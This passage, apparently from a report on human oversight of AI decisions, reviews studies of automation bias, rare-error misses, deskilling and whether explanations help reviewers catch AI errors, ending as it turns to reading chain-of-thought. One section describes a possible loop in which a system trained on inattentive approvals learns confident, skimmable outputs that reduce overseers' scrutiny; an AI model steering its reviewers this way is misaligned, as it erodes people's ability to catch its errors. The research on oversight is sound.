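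The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those with partly faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The group with partly faulty advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, by 18.3 points. Because only half of that group's advice was faulty, the average difference probably understates the harm. If the sound advice worked equally well in both groups, the faulty advice lowered scores by roughly 28 points on the three cases where it appeared. Scores fell even though using the advice was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the participants consulted it.

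The trial had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, so it can't show that the training was useless. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it measures how much bad advice hurts relative to good advice, but gives little evidence about whether these doctors would be better off without the model.

A second trial tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the group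 saw both the accuracy figure and the ratings, the trial can't separate their effects. The ratings seem more likely to have mattered, since only they indicated which recommendations to doubt.

Trials with unaltered advice have more mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Physicians using GPT-4 may have scored lower than the model alone because they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test this.

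Two later randomised trials, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, found benefits. In 2025, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In 2026, Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it was used as a first or second opinion. Neither trial showed that doctors with the model did better than the model alone.

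An obvious defence against anchoring is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this order with 46 physicians and 736 answers to dermatology questions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. Committing first did not remove the problem, because physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Nobody in the study saw the AI's answer first, so we don't know how much committing first helped. The physicians were also much more likely to abandon a right answer if they thought the sources supported the AI.

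### People who neither obey nor correct

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on whether human overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. They then used these people as "applicants" for jobs and loans, and trained AI systems to predict how well each would do. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality among other information, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The "fair" systems ignored both characteristics.

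Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from a fair system and a third saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told those with AI which system they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

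The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

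The AI's weak influence still changed who lost out. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair system, but with the generic system the professionals discriminated against women, and Italian applicants also lost out. A reviewer can thus reject many of a biased system's recommendations and still pass on its bias, because the ones they accept skew the overall result. The catch rate alone would not reveal this, and none of the 12 choices had to look wrong on its own.

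In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they had a fair system, a generic system or none. The fair system failed to remove people's own biases, but there is no sign that it increased their effect. These data support a slightly weaker claim than the paper's further conclusion that people overrode the fair system to favour the candidates they personally preferred.

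In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, says that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That seems fair for overseers who choose quickly between short profiles, but someone who can interview the applicants and compare hundreds of past decisions might do better.

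### Errors that hardly ever come

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when there is no machine recommendation to defer to. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1 percent of bags contained one as when 50 percent did. Research reviewed in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found the effect in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers, and found that it is hard to reduce.

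*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect through two decisions a searcher makes: how much evidence to demand before calling something a target, and how long to keep looking before giving up. As targets become rare, people demand more evidence, so they miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. Most studies find that people's ability to tell targets from other things, called sensitivity, changes much less.

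Demanding more evidence is partly sensible. Suppose a vague description of how a worker left her job is 20 times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a draft with this flaw is wrong are

odds before seeing the flaw × 20

If one draft in ten is wrong, a draft with the flaw has a 69 percent chance of being wrong. That chance drops to 29 percent if one draft in 50 is wrong, and to 4 percent if one in 500 is. A referee who rejects drafts that are more likely wrong than right would therefore reject the flawed draft in the first case and sign it in the other two, with the same eyesight, knowledge and effort in all three. This rule makes sense if missing an error does as much harm as wrongly overriding the machine, but it is dangerous if the missed error is a cancer.

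#### The same cancers, common and rare

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they mixed 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. They added the cases slowly enough that only about 1 percent of the scans showed cancer. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half of the scans showed cancer.

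The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, and their decisions affected no patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, not more, which would strengthen the result. But a rough calculation suggests that caution about rare events doesn't explain everything. Sensitivity is usually measured as

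d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. It comes to about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.8 and the radiologists had only become more reluctant to call a scan abnormal, the observed drop in false alarms would go with a miss rate of about 17 percent, well short of 30. The remainder could come from giving up the search sooner, from interruptions in the clinic, or from chance, since there were only 50 scans of each kind.

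#### Whether reviewers find out they were wrong

Most reviewers of AI decisions seldom learn whether they were right, which may strongly affect their judgments. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report targets when they were rare, but only if the researchers told them after each trial whether they had been correct. With this feedback, a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers teaches people to expect nothing. Without it, the shift mostly disappeared, and in some sorting tasks it reversed, so that people began to count borderline items as targets.

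A referee who signs a thousand drafts without getting any feedback might therefore be less prone to this effect than laboratory results suggest. But the clinic study is evidence against this, because radiologists there still missed far more cancers even though they do not learn the truth after each mammogram. Feedback can also help. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, people who saw a short run of frequent targets with feedback became more willing to report targets, and they remained so in the next stretch, when targets were rare.

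The benefit may be brief in other settings. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an AI agent whose output sometimes contained a silent defect, an error that no failed test or warning reveals. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper treats the pattern as suggestive.

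#### What a better system does to its reviewer

A more accurate system is harder to supervise in the sense that its reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of its errors, but more errors won't necessarily get through. The miss rates from the mammography study can serve purely as an illustration. If a system is wrong in 500 of 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who misses 12 percent of the errors lets 60 through, while if it is wrong in only ten, a reviewer who misses 30 percent lets three through. The more accurate system is much safer overall, though its reviewer adds less protection than the catch rate for the less accurate system would suggest.

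Most of the decline may also happen before a system becomes very accurate. Evans and colleagues considered the difference between 0.3 and 1 percent too small to affect their results. An agency whose system improves from 2 percent errors to 0.2 percent might therefore see little further decline just because errors are rarer. The danger is greatest where an organisation relies on a person to stop a rare disaster but has measured their catch rate only on a test where errors were common.

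Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who see the same low rate of targets can develop the same bias, so their mistakes tend to coincide. Two reviewers who each miss 30 percent of errors would together miss 9 percent if their mistakes were independent, but the full 30 percent if the second missed everything the first did.

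Sending reviewers the riskiest cases should work better. In the earlier example, a good risk score raised the share of wrong decisions in the reviewed set from 2 to almost 12 percent. That example assumed a fixed catch rate of 60 percent. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when AI sorts scans by expected cancer rate, the higher rate in a radiologist's list may subconsciously change how readily they call a scan abnormal. The catch rate and the number of false overrides could then both rise along with the error rate.

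### What people lose when the machine does the work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can take away the abilities a human supervisor needs. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft.

Designers automate a task because they consider people slow or unreliable, but they can't automate all of it, so they leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The machine fails mostly in unusual conditions, so taking over requires more skill than running the process on an ordinary day. But skill fades without use, and people learn how a process behaves largely by controlling it and seeing what happens. An operator who only watches has little chance to maintain or build that skill. The operator also lacks the feel for the current situation that someone already in control would have, and has to develop it when time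 is short.

People are poor at monitoring machines because their attention drifts when almost nothing happens. If the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may have no way to tell whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The first operators of an automated plant learned the work by hand, an advantage their successors lack.

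The same could happen in Nevada. A referee who has written rulings for 15 years can use that experience when reviewing the draft, but someone hired next year might never write a ruling from scratch. How much skill a reviewer loses depends on which parts of the work the machine takes over. Referees would still hold hearings, so they would keep practising questioning witnesses and judging their credibility, but they would lose practice in finding the law and writing the decision.

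#### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known direct evidence of lost skill is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez examines in detail. Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered only colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed these 1,443 procedures.

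The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of unaided procedures (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it was still associated with AI after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

In the study, unaided detection fell after AI came in, but this doesn't establish that AI was the cause. The researchers didn't randomly assign centres to use AI, and the patients, the season or some other feature of the clinics' work could have differed between the two periods. Centres that went without AI during the same six months would have made a useful comparison. Even if AI was responsible, three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts. The doctors may have kept their skill but come to rely on a prompt and searched less attentively without one, which a hospital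 might fix more easily than lost skill.

Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other eligible study that directly measured unaided performance after exposure to medical AI. Sánchez worked alone and the search was not exhaustive, but it suggests that the widely cited concern about lost skill still depends on a single before-and-after comparison. There is stronger evidence that AI helps while it is in use. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, AI assistance raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent.

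#### Code that nobody quite understands

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Balepur and colleagues in which programmers with coding agents did better on the first task but understood the code less well. When they later had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of their initial advantage.

This differs from the loss Bainbridge described, because the programmers could have kept all their general ability and never learned how this particular program worked. The effect on a reviewer is much the same, since spotting a mistake in a change requires understanding the code around it. But the remedies differ. Practising without AI on Fridays would maintain general skill but wouldn't teach anyone how the code written with AI on other days works.

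### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend Bainbridge's argument and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say overseeing AI agents requires critical judgement, knowledge of the field and an up-to-date grasp of what the agent is doing. Long use of AI weakens all three, they argue, so people get worse at oversight the longer they do it.

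Inattentive review can also make itself worse through training. A tired or detached overseer approves plans that merely sound fluent. If a developer treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version on them, the system may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The overseer then pays even less attention, and the next round of approvals is even less informative.

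Their position paper gathers existing research and presents no new data. The research includes the Polish study, early brain-activity measurements of people who wrote essays with a language model, and accounts from software developers who found it hard to stay engaged. This research gives reasonable grounds for thinking that people who hand over a task may practise it less, think about it less or lose track of it. The claim that this applies to people who oversee agents over months or years is an inference.

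Most of the evidence also concerns people who use AI to do their own work. Mitchell and colleagues focus on people who both use and oversee AI, and the distinction between the two roles matters less for them than for dedicated reviewers. Someone who checks other people's AI output all day, investigates the errors and hears about the results might even get better at checking. Testing the slogan would require following such reviewers over time and comparing them with people who still do the task themselves.

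The feedback loop is more speculative. Some evidence supports individual links, such as findings that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. But Mitchell and colleagues call the whole loop "potential" and present no case in which it ran from start to finish. A developer could break the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality before training on them.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Its reply is that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

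Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, and regularly do the underlying task unaided. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, also argues for regular practice, which it compares to pilots having to fly without the autopilot. Both practices take time. A referee who writes every tenth ruling from scratch loses some of the time the system was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

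### When a person and a machine do better together

Several of these experiments use planted errors or cases selected because the AI is wrong. This is the right way to measure deference, but it reveals little about how people and AI perform in ordinary work. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

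People and AI together tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is likely because people who are better at a task can also tell more often which of the AI's answers to reject. If so, a reviewer becomes less useful as the system overtakes them, even if they are neither lazy nor too trusting. The combinations also did better when the task was to create something than when it was to make a decision, which is what a reviewer does.

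Radiologists and AI can work well together in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Sánchez reports that the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was no worse, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. If radiologists had been deferring to a poor system, more cancers should have appeared between screenings.

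Deference was also uncommon in a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the wrong prediction in 12 of them. That is 10 percent of the wrong predictions, far below the 54 percent or more that misled or failed to help the radiologists in the mammography experiment. Some of the other 108 may have been cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.

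Chanda and colleagues likewise found that the physicians in their study were selective about which advice they followed. They adopted correct advice in 64 percent of cases where they had been wrong, and resisted incorrect advice in 65 percent of cases where they had been right. With pure automation bias, the first figure would have been high and the second near zero.

Sánchez suggests that these differences depend on how easily the person can check the output. A mark on a mammogram directs a radiologist to one spot, which takes little effort to examine. A language model's diagnosis is a finished conclusion, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. If this is right, a referee should be better at catching a wrong statute than a wrong finding about why the cook left. This is still a hypothesis, because none of the trials varied how hard the output was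 to check while keeping the task and the AI's accuracy the same.

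## Whether explanations help a reviewer catch errors

If Sánchez is right that people catch more errors when an output is easy to check, a system could help reviewers by showing them something that makes checking easier. Designers call this an explanation, a term that covers several different things. The table shows what each could look like beside the draft ruling that the hotel cook resigned.

| What the referee sees | What it lets the referee check | What it leaves hidden |
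|---|---|---|
| The input features that weighed most, such as the words "walked out", highlighted in the transcript | Whether the system relied on something irrelevant | Whether the conclusion is right |
| Three similar past appeals and their outcomes | Whether the cook's case resembles them | Whether those appeals were decided correctly |
| A confidence score of 91 percent | Which drafts deserve the most time | The reason for any doubt, and errors made with high confidence |
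| A written rationale arguing that she resigned | Whether the argument holds together | Facts the argument omits, and whether this reasoning produced the ruling |
| A citation to page 41 of the transcript | Whether that page supports the statement | Evidence that no citation points to |

None of these would direct the referee to the letter that the system skipped.

### When a check is worth the effort

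People often accept a system's wrong output, which researchers call overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this isn't an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, often without noticing that they do so. A simple version of the idea is that a reviewer checks an output if

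p × d × L > C

Here p is the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong, d is the probability that a check would expose the error, and L is the reviewer's loss if the error is missed. C is the verification cost, meaning the time and effort the check takes.

Suppose a three-minute check again costs $2 and exposes 60 percent of errors, and a missed error matters as much to the reviewer as losing $50. A reviewer who has found one wrong draft in the first ten expects a check to save $3, so checking is worthwhile. After 20 more drafts, all correct, the reviewer's estimate of the error rate falls to one in 30. The expected saving is now only $1, so the reviewer stops checking. From then on, the reviewer discovers few errors and has little evidence to correct their trust if the system gets worse.

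It may make sense for a reviewer to stop checking drafts even when the agency would be better off if the checks continued. If a wrong ruling does $1,000 of harm and 2 percent of drafts are wrong, a check is worth $12 to the agency and 60 cents to the reviewer.

An explanation that cuts the check to 30 seconds lowers the cost of the check to 33 cents. The reviewer would then keep checking until they believed that only about 1.1 percent of drafts were wrong, instead of stopping at 6.7 percent. But an explanation can also make the system look competent without making its output easier to check. That lowers p without changing C, so the reviewer checks less. A persuasive rationale for a wrong answer may also lower d by convincing the reviewer that the answer is right.

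### Testing the account with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 crowd workers had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

Drawing the route on small and medium mazes made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest maze, a 50-by-50 grid that takes a lot of searching to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the route was drawn. A list of the same steps in words ("left, up, right") was no better than the suggestion alone, presumably because the list was also hard to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents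 instead of one cent.

In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true rate may not be zero, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they can plainly see is wrong.

These results support the account's claims about effort and reward. They don't test whether people check less as their trust grows, because the researchers deliberately held trust steady by withholding the AI's accuracy and giving no feedback during the main task. *Looks Fine to Me* found that people caught more silent defects right after a visible failure, which fits the idea that trust reduces checking, but the sample was small. The drawn routes were also unusually good explanations, because anyone who looked closely enough could see every error.

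### Explanations that settle the question

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the system's answer. For this purpose, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes how the system reached that answer.

They illustrate this with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. A person who is right 80 percent of the time alone could still benefit from it if the explanations made it obvious when the AI was right. That person would accept the AI's answer in those 10 percent of cases and solve the rest unaided, for an overall accuracy of 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 percent.

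A cited passage can help a reviewer check an answer. For example, if a system says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reviewer can confirm the answer in seconds.

The same kind of highlighting fails in Fok and Weld's other example, in which a system judges whether a film review is positive. It labels the review positive and highlights the opening praise for the special effects, but the critic ends by calling the film terrible. A reader can catch the error only by reading the whole review, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

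The citation in the cook's draft falls between these examples. If page 41 contains the manager's testimony that she resigned, the referee can quickly confirm that the manager said so, but whether she did resign also depends on what the other witnesses said. Fok and Weld expect a similar problem in a maze where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. A route to one exit shows that it can be reached, but to check that it is the nearest, a person also needs the shortest routes to the other two. Similarly, a referee needs the best evidence on both sides to decide whether she resigned.

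Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't allow verification. The combination failed to beat both in 21 of these, and in the remaining three it beat both even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were out, so knowing which explanations had helped could have influenced their judgment of which ones allowed verification.

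Explanations that show similar past cases are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's argument. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes studies by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified tables of data or short texts with an AI's help. Showing similar past cases was the only type of explanation that improved overall performance, while highlighting the important features did not. A past case can't prove that the present answer is right, but its known outcome gives the person some independent evidence. Fok and Weld allow for partial verification, so the finding doesn't refute them, but it makes their claim less clear-cut.

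### More agreement, whether the answer is right or wrong

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded them to follow it would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore tested explanations with AI systems about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

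On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88 percent of the time. No type of explanation significantly beat the confidence score on any task, even when a human expert had written the explanation. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

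On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

#### Rationales and sources from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether each answer came with a written explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

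| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants agree more often with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone helped them tell the two apart. Sources helped even though participants clicked on one in only 22 to 28 percent of cases. Some of the benefit may have come from those who did click, since 45 participants wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. With sources alone, participants also spent half a minute longer on wrong answers than they did with neither sources nor explanations.

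Even with sources alone, people were right on only about 53 percent of questions, barely better than chance. The low figure reflects the questions more than sources in general, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The sources were also real and relevant. Links to invented or unrelated pages could instead make a wrong answer more credible to people who don't open them.

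Some explanations contained evidence that the answer was wrong. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, or about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself like this. Comparing two numbers in the same paragraph is easy, but it works only if the model makes this sort of mistake.

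The length and tone of an answer can matter too. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people favour longer, more detailed explanations, so a reviewer may trust a long rationale more than they should. Their own experiment didn't vary length. They also report that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on language models appropriately. Wording such as "I'm not sure, but" might help a reviewer only if the model uses it more often when it is wrong.

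#### Faster checking, fewer errors caught

The experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reviewer's job. In it, 162 members of the US public checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only a language model's explanation. The catch rates and false overrides below are calculated from each group's average accuracy and acceptance.

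| Shown with the answer | Time per correct judgement | Catch rate | False overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | about 81% | about 16% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 seconds | about 41% | about 2% |

People given explanations worked fastest but missed most of the errors. All three groups were about equally confident, so those with explanations apparently didn't notice how much they were missing. The problem was also hard to see in overall accuracy, which ranged only from 81 to 86 percent because the people who missed the most errors also rejected the fewest correct answers.

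The three paragraphs seem the best compromise here, but that depends on how often the system is wrong. If only 20 of 1,000 answers were wrong and these rates stayed the same, about 160 answers would be wrong after review with the paragraphs, compared with 31 after review with explanations and 20 with no review. These figures are not a forecast, because real reviewers would probably reject fewer answers if errors were that rare. But they illustrate why a tool that works well in a test with many errors may do badly in ordinary use.

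Accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple details such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with an explanation. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since one paragraph can show where a study took place but may not list every threat to a species.

The experiment was a hard test for written explanations. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model told to look for errors might have helped participants more. A description of how an AI worked can also reassure people. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that participants justified wrong answers by pointing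 to an agent's "reasonable" process.

#### A case where rationales clearly helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a large benefit from written rationales on LSAT questions. Eighty students each answered ten questions with the help of ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5 percent, while those who also saw its rationales scored 72.5 percent, better than the model's own 60 percent.

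The rationales helped students whether the model's answer was right or wrong. Students accepted 89.2 percent of the model's correct answers, up from 62.5 percent. When the model was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5 percent of the time, up from 27.5 percent. Rationales by human experts helped less, with an overall score of 55.5 percent. Showing the model's probability for each option didn't help, perhaps because the model often gave its wrong answers a very high probability.

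The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where a person works out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students had an accuracy of 37.0 percent on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after then seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

The results may differ because an LSAT rationale and its question are both in words, so readers can compare the argument with the text line by line. With a verbal account of a visual pattern, they first have to translate the words back into shapes. But the two tasks also used different models and explanations, so the studies can't isolate the cause. Each LSAT group had only 20 students, and the researchers had picked the questions. The LSAT result is still good evidence that written rationales don't always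 make people more gullible.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that push people to think before they accept a suggestion. People either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

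The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| Condition | Followed the wrong suggestion | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanations | 64% | 8% |
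| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

When the AI gave bad advice, forcing people to think improved their accuracy, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people less willing to follow correct suggestions, which probably explains why the overall gain was so small. Forcing could therefore be worthwhile where missing an AI error does much more harm than rejecting a correct suggestion, but less so where both are equally harmful.

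Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones and liked and trusted them slightly less, though the differences in liking and trust could be due to chance. An organisation that judged these designs by user satisfaction might drop them even if they helped reviewers catch more errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to gain more from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, their rate of getting both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2 to 11 percent, while other participants showed no clear improvement on that measure.

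A 30-second delay on each of 1,200 cases a day would use up ten of the agency's 60 reviewer hours, unless the reviewers spent the delay studying the case. Answering first can take much more time. A Nevada referee who decided every appeal before opening the draft would save time only on the writing.

Committing to an answer also makes people defend it. In the visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82 percent of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36 percent of the time when they were most confident. Confident reviewers are therefore less likely to abandon a correct answer, but also less likely to accept good advice when they are wrong.

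Fok and Weld discuss a different way to keep people thinking, in which the system presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one. For the cook's appeal, it could set the manager's testimony beside the testimony that contradicts it. The referee would have no conclusion to anchor on but would have to do more of the work, and the system's presentation would still lack any evidence it had missed.

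### Whether experts get more from explanations

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers or students. The cost-benefit account suggests that experts should benefit more from some explanations, because they can check them faster and more reliably. A referee who knows unemployment law may see in seconds that a cited statute doesn't apply, while a lay reviewer would first have to learn the law. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less inclined to accept a model's explanations, but they didn't test any curators.

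Chanda and colleagues found that sources that seem to support a wrong answer can mislead even physicians. Kim and colleagues found that sources made lay people less likely to accept wrong answers, but their participants had accurate sources that could expose an error. The two findings therefore don't show that lay people use sources better than physicians.

None of these studies gave experts and lay people the same outputs with and without explanations, which a fair comparison would require. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience but didn't vary whether they saw an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations would narrow or widen the gap between experienced and inexperienced readers.

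## Whether reading a model's reasoning or internals makes up for missing understanding

A reviewer who can't judge an output might still learn something from how the system produced it. With a language model, the reviewer can examine the chain of thought, which is the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers, and the activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word.

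Suppose the chain of thought behind the cook's draft ruling contains the sentence "The employer has a lawyer and she doesn't, so she probably resigned." The referee would know to distrust the draft without rereading the transcript. But this works only if the chain of thought includes whatever determined the answer.

### Planting a hint

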